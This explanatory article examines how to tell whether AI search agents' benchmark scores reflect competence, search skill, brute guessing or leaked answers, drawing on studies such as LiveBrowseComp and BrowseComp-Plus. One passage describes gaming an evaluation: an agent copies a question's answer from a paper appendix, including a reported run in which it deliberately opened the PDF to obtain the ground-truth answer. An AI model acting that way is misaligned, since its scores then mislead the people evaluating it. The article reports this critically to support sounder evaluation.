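# Whether AI agents' correct answers come from competence or search effort, and how to tell

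## How an agent that searches arrives at an answer

A search agent is an AI system that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine and reading some of the pages that come back. It may also run some code before writing its answer. Developers offer these systems as research assistants and track their progress by measuring the share of hard questions with known answers that they get right. This share is hard to interpret because a correct answer can come from a fact the system absorbed in training, skilful searching, so many guesses that one was bound to fit, the software wrapped around the language model, or a web page that happens to give the answer. Predicting how the system will do on a new question requires knowing which of these produced its correct answers.

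### The parts and the loop

The reasoning comes from a language model, a trained network whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while it works. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, treat the model as a function that takes context and returns output. The context is all the text the model can read at that moment. Its length is counted in tokens, chunks of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. The model's prior knowledge, which many papers call "parametric" or "intrinsic" knowledge, is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, before it retrieves anything.

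A model cannot open a web page on its own, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless something puts the earlier text back into its context. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that opens pages and restores this text. According to Pan and colleagues, the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results return to it, how the run recovers from failures, and when the run may stop. An agent is the model and the harness working together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating both. Developers revise harness code far more often than they retrain models, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, and an update can change the tools, the context or how a run ends without changing the model.

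At the start of a run, the harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, the question and a description of each tool. The model writes some reasoning and then either a tool call or a final answer. If it writes a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so the model can use the result to choose its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the run. The complete record of the run, including the reasoning and tool results, is the trajectory.

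*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, used a set-up typical of current research. Its search tool returned up to ten results, each with an address and a snippet. A second tool took an address and a stated goal, and returned the page's content summarised for that goal. A third ran Python code. The agent was limited to 256,000 tokens of context and 250 steps per question. When it hit either limit, the harness inserted a message telling the model to answer from what it had gathered so far. An agent that would otherwise have kept searching or given up therefore still submitted an answer, which was occasionally right.

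Few runs come near 250 steps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the median number of search calls per run ranged from 14 to 33 across agents. Some models rarely search even when they have a search tool. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models the same search tool and explicitly told them to use it. GPT-5 made about 22 calls per question, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged fewer than one.

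### Four routes to the same answer

These agents face questions like this invented one: "A retired ship's surgeon founded a botanical garden in the 1890s, and a storm wrecked its palm house in the 1920s. The head gardener's son became a composer and named a string quartet after one of the garden's trees. What is the quartet's title?" The answer, also invented, is *The Cork Oak*, by the composer Anton Verrel.

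One agent recalls a likely answer before it searches. In its opening reasoning, it writes that the clues sound like Verrel, who grew up beside a botanical garden and wrote a quartet called *The Cork Oak*. It has made no searches at this point, so the title came from the model's weights. Its first query is Verrel's name plus the title. A concert programme confirms the quartet, a second search confirms the garden, and the agent answers. The searches were still useful, because they would probably have exposed a false memory.

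*LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared, either the model's own reasoning or a retrieved document. For every model it examined, that information came from the model's reasoning in more than half of the queries. This share doesn't measure how many answers the models already knew, because it includes wrong guesses as well as right ones.

A second agent has never come across Verrel. It searches for botanical gardens founded by ships' surgeons and finds a local history page that names one, describes a storm in 1926 and mentions a head gardener called Verrel. The agent searches for the surname, which is new to the trajectory, and finds a composer, then a list of works, then the quartet. It can use each clue only after resolving the one before it. Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such clues sequential constraints in *SearchAtlas*, a method for mapping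 how evidence flows through a run. This agent doesn't need to have known the answer, but it still relies on its model at every turn, to choose the wording of a query or to notice that a surname in the fourth paragraph matters.

The third agent compiles a list of string quartets named after trees and checks them one at a time against the clues, without knowing the answer or following a trail to it. The first forty fail. The forty-first, *The Cork Oak*, fits every clue, so the agent stops. This method is reasonable because the best-known browsing questions are designed to be hard to solve but easy to verify, which makes it practical to check a long list of candidates. Its success does depend on the search budget. With a limit of twenty checks, this agent would have failed, while the limit would not have affected an agent that remembered Verrel.

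The fourth pastes a distinctive phrase from the question into the search box. One result is the appendix of a research paper that reprints the question with its answer underneath, and the agent copies the answer. *Glasseek* (2026) documents a real run in which a search result exposed a labelled "ground truth" answer in a paper. The agent then opened the PDF, stating that its goal was to find the ground truth answer to its question.

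Real trajectories mix these routes. An agent might follow leads as far as the garden, recall the composer, and then check three quartets to find the one with a tree in its title. Sorting whole runs into four categories would therefore be artificial, but the distinction still matters because the routes fail under different conditions. Recall would have been useless if the question had concerned a garden that opened last month, and the copying agent would have needed another route if the search engine had left out the paper's appendix.

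### Why the score cannot separate them

All four agents submit *The Cork Oak*, and all four get full marks. The grader is usually another language model that receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. *LiveBrowseComp* instructs its grader to "focus only on whether the answers match". This is sensible because it keeps the grader from second-guessing the reference answer, but it also means the score can't reflect how the agent found its answer.

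*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training such agents, describes two versions of one agent with the same accuracy. One searches and reads before answering, while the other ignores its search tool and answers from memory. Only the searching version can be expected to handle questions beyond what its model memorised.

Two agents can be about equally accurate while searching very different amounts. Sang and colleagues ran different models in the same harness, taken from the open search agent Tongyi DeepResearch. Across three test sets, the agent answered 57.4% of questions correctly with its own model and 58.1% with GPT-5. On the hardest set, the median run contained 67 search queries with its own model and 21 with GPT-5. The accuracy figures don't show that the two systems cost very different amounts to run, and there is no reason to expect them to fail on the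 same questions.

The number of searches doesn't show how an agent reached its answer. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which builds search tasks that resist shortcuts, recorded how many retrieval calls a successful run made and when the answer first appeared. A run may find the answer near the start and then make dozens more calls for verification or on detours. A long run may therefore include an early lucky hit, while a short one may reflect good recall or a well-aimed query. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says average pass rates "can flatten important nuances if used in isolation" and recommends reading the trajectories as well.

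### One attempt, several attempts

Models generate text with some randomness, so an agent may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Evaluators therefore often run every question several times, and the ways they summarise the results are easy to confuse.

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. An evaluator can estimate it with less noise by making k attempts at each question, working out the share that succeeded, and averaging those shares over all the questions. The result is called avg@k, and the definitions in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) make explicit that it measures the same quantity as pass@1. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) reports both the average and pass@k, which is good practice because each provides information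 the other lacks.

Suppose two agents each make four attempts at ten questions. The first answers five questions correctly every time and never gets the other five. The second gets every question right on exactly two of its four attempts. Both have an avg@4 of 50%, but the first has a pass@4 of 50% and the second has a pass@4 of 100%.

The gap also appears in real cases. *LiveBrowseComp* reports an avg@4 of 60.4 for MiniMax M2.5 with tools on BrowseComp, the browsing test on which several later ones are based. The paper's figures for the model's performance without tools and the gain from adding them imply a pass@4 of 73.0, nearly thirteen points higher. Both scores are valid descriptions of the same agent on the same test. The higher one is the right one to use if somebody can recognise the correct attempt among the four. A programmer with a good test suite often can, but a person who asks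 a research question because they don't know the answer usually can't.

### Several agents on one question

What counts as a single attempt can also include searches by several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses the question, saves a plan, and creates subagents, typically three to five, each with its own context and part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to send out more. When it has enough information, it ends the research, and a separate agent adds the citations. Under the prompt's instructions, effort increases with difficulty. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research may get more than ten subagents.

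Parallel work uses many tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. The whole team still submits one answer, which an evaluator will record as one attempt. If ten subagents split up the tree-named quartets, the third route becomes much faster, but the result is still recorded as pass@1. The k in these measures counts submitted answers and doesn't limit the work behind each one, so a reader has to look at token use to see how much work was done.

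### The test sets

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web, each with a short answer that is easy to check. Annotators for LiveBrowseComp, a later benchmark based on BrowseComp, solved 30% of them, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the original questions but replaces the live web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark the documents that support each answer, so an experimenter can control exactly what the agent is able to find. LiveBrowseComp has 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the set was built, to keep models from answering from prior knowledge.

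Humanity's Last Exam is closer to a written examination. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 expert contributors, covering over a hundred subjects, with 41% of the questions in mathematics. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer and asked for ones that a quick internet search would not answer. Evaluators now run the exam both with and without tools. In the *LiveBrowseComp* study, tools raised several models' scores by fewer than ten points.

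SWE-bench is a programming test with 2,294 problems drawn from issues reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the agent must change the project's code to resolve each issue, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers screened, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before. The agent searches a code repository instead of the web, but it can still remember a fix, trace a bug to its source, try patches until the tests pass, or copy a published solution.

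## Deciding what the score should be evidence of

Suppose an agent answers 58% of BrowseComp's questions correctly. That score describes one model in one harness, working within one budget (the limit on tokens, steps, time or money for each task) on one set of questions. People run evaluations to learn something broader. A researcher choosing between models uses the score to judge the model, the engineer who maintains the agent uses it to judge the whole system, and a librarian who might offer the agent to the public uses it to predict how often people will get a right answer. These conclusions need different evidence, so an evaluator has to pick one before choosing a test.

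### Model, agent or user

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people treat the same score as a property of the model when comparing papers, of the benchmark when tracking progress in the field, and of the agent when deciding what to deploy. They consider only the last use well-defined, because published comparisons rarely disclose the harness or hold it constant.

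A claim about the model therefore needs a comparison in which the harness can't explain the difference, such as several models running in the same harness. Even then, the ranking holds only for that harness, as Zhang and colleagues accept. A claim about the agent is easier to support because the harness is part of what the evaluator is measuring. But calling even this claim "well-defined" is a little generous, because the same agent gets different scores under different budgets and rules about resubmitting answers. The claim has to include both.

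The librarian's claim needs still more evidence. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* distinguishes what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might write malware with the help of a model that couldn't write it alone. People can also get less from a model than it is capable of, since they ask vague questions and BrowseComp's questions are precise. To forecast what users will get, an evaluator needs questions like theirs, the budget they will have, and one submitted answer per question.

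### Competence and performance

Claims about the model rest on a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of language in concrete situations. Performance would mirror competence only in an ideal speaker with no limits on memory or attention, whereas real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan.

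The sentence "The key that the guard that the thief bribed lost was brass" follows the rules of English, but most people have to work it out on paper. Chomsky attributed this kind of difficulty to limited memory and reserved the word "acceptable" for sentences that people understand immediately, "without paper-and-pencil analysis". He also warned that nobody can observe competence directly or extract it from data by any known procedure. An investigator has to infer it from performance, which has other causes too.

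Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on research with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists tested whether they do know, without requiring control of the hands, by showing them objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected them to fall. Removing a constraint can also confirm a failure. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim, in case only his vocal tract was preventing speech. Nim learned some words but never acquired the syntax, which gave the researchers better grounds for thinking that he lacked the competence.

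Firestone derives three ways to compare people and machines fairly: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which looks less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similarly restricted choice, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

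A low step limit or a tool that garbles web pages can hide what a search agent's model can do. Firestone is mainly concerned with failures that make a system look worse than it is. Evaluators of search agents also have to worry about successes that make an agent look better than it is. Firestone acknowledges that two systems can perform equally well for different underlying reasons.

Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller had already described such a pair in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963). One device stores the rules of arithmetic but has too little working space for long calculations. Another can do the same calculations because its designer built it for only those. They behave identically until they get more memory. The first can then handle longer calculations without further instruction, while the second needs a redesign.

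This suggests testing agents by increasing a resource and seeing whether they can solve questions they couldn't before. An improvement is evidence against a fixed stock of memorised answers, but it doesn't prove that the agent has a good method, because someone guessing at random also does better with more guesses.

### What the model would do if it "tried"

Harding and Sharadin define capability with this problem in mind. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and don't assume that a model has intentions. An output counts as a try if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at X.

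They propose a behavioural check. An evaluator might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but if the evaluator changes 23 to 24, the model will probably still output 57, so addition doesn't explain the correct answer. A model that was adding would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording did. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and measures success on the rest, under several sets of background conditions such as different prompts. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

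The check also deals with memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who appears to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised which is which. Kevin could still earn a living at an auction house that handled only those vases. In the same way, an agent that copies from a paper's appendix is good at answering published test questions for as long as the paper stays online.

Harding and Sharadin's account can apply to claims about the model or the agent, depending on where the evaluator draws the boundary. They count only the trained function as the model and treat the surrounding software as background conditions. They call this choice largely conventional, and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations may reasonably count as part of the model.

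An agent that gives the right answer once in a thousand tries fails the reliability requirement in ordinary conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how training affects reasoning, would also distinguish this from stable capability. It treats success as practically impossible below one threshold and reliable above another, with an uncertain region between them. The agent falls in that region unless the evaluator sets the reliability threshold extremely low.

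But Harding and Sharadin require success under only one set of conditions, and an evaluator can construct a very favourable one. Suppose the harness makes 5,000 attempts and passes each answer to a program that recognises correct ones. If the attempts are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The requirement to try is good at excluding rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, but it doesn't exclude brute repetition, because every attempt is a genuine try.

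It is sensible to attribute the capability to the combination of model, loop and checker, and not to the model alone. The checker picks out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones, which the model can't do. The combination is useful where answers are easy to check automatically, such as by running tests on code. It can also be dangerous, and Harding and Sharadin note that even one success may matter for some harmful tasks. Someone asking the model for the title of a string quartet has no checker and would get a wrong answer 999 times in a thousand.

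The example also shows why an evaluator has to define what counts as a try. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, to exclude lucky one-off successes. With five runs and one answer per run, the one-in-a-thousand agent would pass on about one task in 100,000. But the study allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted a run as solved if any of them was correct. An agent that used all 999 for independent guesses would solve 63% of its runs and pass on about 94% of tasks. The models in the study usually stopped far sooner, often because they had begun repeating themselves, but the rule excludes lucky successes only if the evaluator also limits the answers per run.

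Single failures need the same caution. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, partly because one failure may come from an ambiguously worded question or from software that misread the answer.

### Is persistence a skill or only spending?

McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model at a single tight budget to "evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure". A model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. Chomsky made the same point about memory, and it is persuasive up to a point. But they also found that, at large budgets, newer models generally succeed more often and solve harder tasks. If persistence depended only on the number of tokens used, the same budget should improve every model's results by about the same amount. To use a long run well, an agent must recognise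 a dead end, keep track of what it has ruled out and choose a better lead.

The opposing worry is that a large budget makes a weak model look better than it is by giving it so many chances that it eventually finds a right answer. Some results from the same study support this. When the researchers divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them, older models tended to gain more than newer ones. Scoring only the first or last answer in a run, instead of the best, lowered success on most of the benchmarks.

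The comparison with a human expert is weakest here, because an expert with a whole afternoon still hands in one answer, while the models could submit many. In half of the experiment, the harness also reported after each submission whether it was right. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where an outside check exists, such as running the code, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

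Both sides can be right about different agents, because the answer depends on how an agent uses the extra tokens. An agent that traces a garden to its gardener and then to a composer uses each discovery to choose its next search. Cutting its run in half stops it partway, and a second half-length run may stop at the same point. An agent that only guesses loses nothing when its run is split. An evaluator can therefore compare one long run with several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. If the long run does better, even when any success among the short ones counts, the agent is building on its earlier work.

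The agent that checks a list of tree-named quartets falls between these cases. It deserves some credit for method because it avoids checking the same candidate twice, but it doesn't use what it learns to pick a better one.

The right budget then depends on the claim. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded actors could achieve, and results at low budgets what is accessible to people with less money. Similarly, a ten-hour run says little about how well an agent would serve a user who will wait two minutes for an answer.

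### Do the tools belong to the competence?

A test of an agent's research ability should let it search, because knowing where to look and when to distrust the results is part of that ability, as it is for a historian using a library. GPT-5 searched far more than Qwen3-32B with the same tool, so access to the tool doesn't produce the searching by itself. A tool can also reveal competence that was already there, as paper does for someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but can't hold a long sum in their head.

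The objection is that a tool can replace the competence instead. A calculator gets someone who can't add through an arithmetic test. Paper provides only working space, but a search engine provides content, which may include the answer. An agent that pastes in the question and copies the top result has done no scholarship. One way to detect this is to give the same tool to a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, the tool probably accounts for most of the score.

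Much of the disagreement disappears when the evaluator states the competence precisely. Answers found with a search engine are evidence that an agent "can find out about chamber music", but not that it "knows about chamber music". The remaining practical question is whether the agent will have search when somebody relies on the claim. A score that depended on web access is little use to a company that blocks it. If the evaluator doesn't know whether search will be available, they should publish results with and without it.

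### Four quantities

An invented agent will make the measurements concrete. On 100 questions, it answers 58 correctly with its tools.

**Closed-book success** is the share of questions the agent answers correctly without any tools. If this is 22%, the model can answer about 22% of the questions from prior knowledge and reasoning, including lucky guesses.

**Gain from tools** is success with tools minus closed-book success, at the same number of attempts. Here it is 58 − 22 = 36 percentage points. This is a net figure, so if misleading pages make the agent miss 4 questions it had answered correctly without tools, the tools must have added correct answers on 40 others. Evaluators should compare the results question by question to see both the gains and the losses.

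**Gain per tenfold budget** is the rise in success when the budget becomes ten times larger. For success rates y₁ and y₂ at budgets b₁ and b₂, it is:

(y₂ − y₁) / log₁₀(b₂ / b₁)

If the agent scores 46% with 200,000 tokens and 58% with 2 million, it gains 12 points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this rate over the last doubling of the budget to see whether success is still rising at the limit. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, a rise of 3 points over that doubling corresponds to roughly 10 points per tenfold increase. They describe anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth. The rate can change with the budget, so an evaluator should report the range of budgets it was measured over and be wary of extrapolating beyond that range.

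**Success at matched cost** is the success rate when competing agents can spend the same amount of money on each question, including retries and any subagents. Suppose one agent scores 58% at $4 per question but 45% at $0.40, while a rival scores 54% at $0.40. The first agent has the higher headline score, but the rival does better when both spend $0.40. Matching tokens instead of money can change the result, because developers charge different prices per token.

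### Search compared with what?

The contribution of search to the 58% is a difference between two conditions, so it is undefined until people specify the alternative they are comparing against.

With no tools, the invented agent scores 22%, so search contributes 36 points. The evaluator could instead run an evidence-blocked test, which keeps the search tool but removes every document that supports the right answer. Suppose the score then falls to 15%, because irrelevant pages sometimes lead the agent to abandon an answer it remembered correctly. By this measure, search contributes 43 points. Using a weaker retriever, the component that ranks documents for each query, might lower the score to 50%, for a contribution of 8 points. Limiting the agent to a single query might lower it to 41%, for a contribution of 17 points. All four contributions are correct, but each measures the effect of a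 different change.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, builds the condition into its definition of capability:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

This is the probability that the model succeeds at task X when the experimenter puts the task's prerequisites into state a. The "do" means that the experimenter imposes the state instead of waiting for it to occur. The experimenter can leave the prerequisites to the model, supply them correctly, or supply them with errors, and each choice gives a separate capability figure. For a search agent, supplying the correct documents would measure how well it reads and reasons once the documents are found, while supplying false ones would measure how easily it is misled.

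Even when the condition is named, the contributions may not add up. Suppose an agent remembers *The Cork Oak* and would also have found it by searching. The answer would still be correct without search, and also without the memory, if that could be removed cleanly. Each cause therefore appears to contribute nothing, although the agent needed at least one of them. Any method of dividing the credit needs a rule for these overlaps.

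The table pairs the claims people commonly draw from a score with a suitable test and the comparison that gives the result its meaning.

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knew the answers | Remove all tools | Success expected from guessing |
| The agent relied on evidence it found | Block the supporting documents but keep the search tool | The same agent with those documents available |
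| The agent did not copy published test answers | Inspect the trajectories and block pages that reprint the questions | The score before blocking |
| The agent makes good use of a larger budget | Measure success at several budgets | Several short runs with the same total budget |
| The agent is dependable | Repeat every question and average the results | The chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
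| One model is better than another | Run both in the same harness, then in others | The ranking in each harness |
| One agent is better value than another | Measure success at matched cost | The rival agent at the same spending limit |
| Users will get correct answers | Use their kinds of questions, their budget and one submitted answer | The answers users get without the agent |

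## Testing what the model knew before it searched

An evaluator can't look up a particular fact in a model's weights, but they can change the test conditions and see which questions the model still answers correctly. They can remove the search tools, block the supporting documents, or ask about events too recent for the model to have learned about in training. *LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, used all three methods on current search agents. Its results are informative, but they support narrower conclusions than those in the paper.

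### Removing the tools

For a closed-book test, the evaluator has to switch off every tool, including any search built into the model's service. The grader, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning allowed should match the run with tools. The instructions about guessing should match too, because a model that has to guess will get more answers right than one that may admit uncertainty.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without search on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of general tasks for assistants with tools. Each model made four attempts at each question, and the reported score, pass@4, counts a question as correct if any of the four attempts was correct. Across the 24 model-test pairs, these closed-book scores averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, the highest being Kimi K2.6's on BrowseComp-ZH. These scores are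 high for tests that developers use to measure search ability.

The models that scored highest without tools didn't necessarily gain the most from them. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 and gained 49.4. Their scores with tools were about three points apart, even though MiniMax M2.5 could answer far more of the questions without searching.

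Some of that difference may come from the models' reasoning settings. For the closed-book test, the researchers switched off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extended reasoning, but they set Seed 2.0's reasoning effort to high and let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have recalled more answers if it could have worked through the clues, and its gain from tools would then have been smaller.

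The scores also include lucky guesses. The closed-book instructions were to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, and a question counts as correct under pass@4 if any of the four guesses is right. If the clues leave ten plausible composers and a model picks one at random each time, it has a 10% chance of being right on one attempt and a 34% chance of being right at least once in four.

For the same reason, a closed-book pass@4 is not comparable with an avg@4 from a run with tools. Subtracting MiniMax M2.5's closed-book pass@4 of 44.5 from its avg@4 of 60.4 with tools gives a gain of 15.9 points, but the like-for-like gain is 28.5. The study calculates this gain correctly, but its main results table gives only avg@4, so a reader who subtracts the closed-book pass@4 from the score in that table will underestimate what the tools contributed.

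The like-for-like gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many questions the agent could solve only with tools. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of the questions with tools and 44.5% without. If it kept every answer it could already give, it solved 28.5% of the questions only with tools. That share is higher if searching led it away from some of those answers. It could be as high as 55.5%, because the two scores add up to 117.5%, which means at least 17.5% of the questions were solved both ways. An evaluator with question-by-question results can calculate the exact share.

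A correct closed-book answer shows that the model's knowledge was enough, but not that the agent used it when it had tools. An agent that could have recalled *The Cork Oak* might still have searched for gardens founded by ships' surgeons and found Anton Verrel that way. Evidence that an agent relied on memory has to come from its trajectories, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, which traced where search queries came from.

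Closed-book tests also miss useful partial knowledge because they count only complete answers. A model that can't name the quartet may still know which botanical gardens ships' surgeons founded, which would save it many searches.

Closed-book scores can help in designing an experiment. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of agents that delegate their searching, needed one fixed model to write answers from the evidence the searchers collected. Without retrieval, DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The study used Qwen3-32B so that better answers would be more likely to reflect better evidence. This was sensible, but the paper goes too far in treating the result as confirmation that Qwen3-32B's correct answers depend on the evidence, since the model could answer nearly one in five questions from memory.

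Each new model needs its own closed-book test. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and several small open models on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. None got more than 2% right without search, and the researchers took the questions to be unanswerable without supporting documents. *LiveBrowseComp* tested larger models on BrowseComp-Plus, and they scored between 19.7 and 44.5 without search. Those models had four attempts, which can at most quadruple a score of 2%, so most of the difference must come from the models and their instructions. On HotpotQA, an older Wikipedia-based question set, GPT-5-mini got up to 69% right without search.

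### Removing the evidence

An evidence-blocked test requires a fixed document library in which annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. The evaluator deletes those documents and rebuilds the search index. They should also search the remaining documents for the answer, including alternative spellings, because the annotators may have missed a page. If the agent can run code, the evaluator has to stop that code from reaching the internet. Everything else stays the same as in the ordinary run.

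*LiveBrowseComp* ran this test on the fixed library that Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus. It removed the marked documents but kept the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Evidence-blocked pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
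| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

According to the study, this suggests that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and go wrong when they can't find confirmation. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* makes the stronger claim that search pulls agents away from correct answers as soon as no confirming results appear. The drop is large and occurs in all six models, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the missing confirmation is only one of several things the test changed at once.

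The hard negatives are the most obvious alternative explanation. An agent that remembers *The Cork Oak* might find a detailed page about another composer whose father was a gardener and change its answer. It would then be responding to a misleading page instead of to the lack of support for its own answer.

Rousseau and colleagues found some evidence that the type of document matters. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query and could make it irrelevant or factually false. The research agent DR-Tulu gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when it received only irrelevant documents, and in 59.1% when it received relevant but false ones. Hard negatives are real pages and needn't contain false statements, but like the false documents, they appear to address the question.

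Agents don't always abandon what they know when they are given false documents. GPT-5-mini, at medium reasoning effort, answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without search. When Rousseau and colleagues gave it only false documents, it got 60% right. HotpotQA asks about well-documented facts, which may be easier to hold on to than a half-remembered answer to a BrowseComp question.

Some of the drop may come from agents declining to answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave models passages directly, without a search tool. They tested each model only on BrowseComp-Plus questions that it had answered wrongly from memory. Gemma 4 had therefore already answered all of its roughly 540 questions. When it received passages on the topic that didn't contain the answer, it declined to answer 383 of them. Nemotron 3 Nano hardly ever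 declined in the same situation.

These questions can't show whether models abandon correct answers, because all the original answers were wrong. The selection also exaggerates the change a little, since a model might decline some of the same questions if it tried them again without passages. Still, Gemma's behaviour suggests that unhelpful passages can make a model much more cautious, and a cautious model would withhold some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

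The instructions in *LiveBrowseComp* may have had the same effect. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to their best answer, while the default search prompt instructed them to "avoid unsupported speculation". Under the search prompt, an agent that remembers an answer but finds no support should arguably withhold it. The default search prompt can't explain the whole drop, because the two Kimi models had their own search prompt and still got the lowest blocked scores.

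Whether declining to answer is a failure depends on what people want from the agent. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its searches find nothing useful, and its grader gives no credit for declining. *DeepStress* gives full credit for declining when all the available evidence is bad. A quiz contestant would prefer the unsupported answer, but a journalist checking a fact would usually want to know that the agent had found no evidence for it.

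A better-controlled experiment would separate these explanations by giving the model the same instructions in four successive runs: one with no tools, one with a search tool that never finds anything, one where the tool returns only irrelevant documents, and one where it also returns hard negatives. In every run, the evaluator would count wrong answers and refusals separately.

Suppose the agent scores 26% with no tools, 23% with the empty search tool, 21% with irrelevant documents and 6% with the hard negatives included. Most of the drop would then come from misleading pages, and the blocked test would mainly be measuring distraction. If the score instead fell to 8% with the empty tool, the study's explanation would look much stronger, since the agent would have abandoned correct answers because it couldn't confirm them. The run with irrelevant documents is a useful check because an agent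 might take an empty list of results to mean the tool is broken.

### Asking about facts too recent to have been learned

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by using questions that the model couldn't answer without searching. The evaluator chooses facts that appeared after the model's training data ends, checks that older sources don't reveal them, and confirms that a person can find them online. The evaluator then gives the model a closed-book test, without tools, to see whether it can already answer. If it can't, the evaluator restores the tools and measures how often the agent finds the answer.

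*LiveBrowseComp* built its 335 questions this way. It drew events from six databases covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and kept only those whose main facts had emerged in the previous 90 days. It also filtered for obscurity, because developers can add famous events to a model within days through later rounds of training. It favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. For news, a language model rated each article by its audience, the fame of those involved and its impact on society, which helped to reduce 459,000 articles to about 1,000. *LiveBrowseComp* also removed facts that might change, such as a film's running box-office total.

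Annotators wrote the questions and recorded every page they used. Each question needed at least one clue from the 90-day window, and its answer couldn't appear in the first three pages of search results for the question. Other people looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected the question if they found replacements for all of them. Three more people tried to solve each remaining question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. The researchers also ran four models eight times each on every question and had people check whether any answers other than the intended one fitted the clues.

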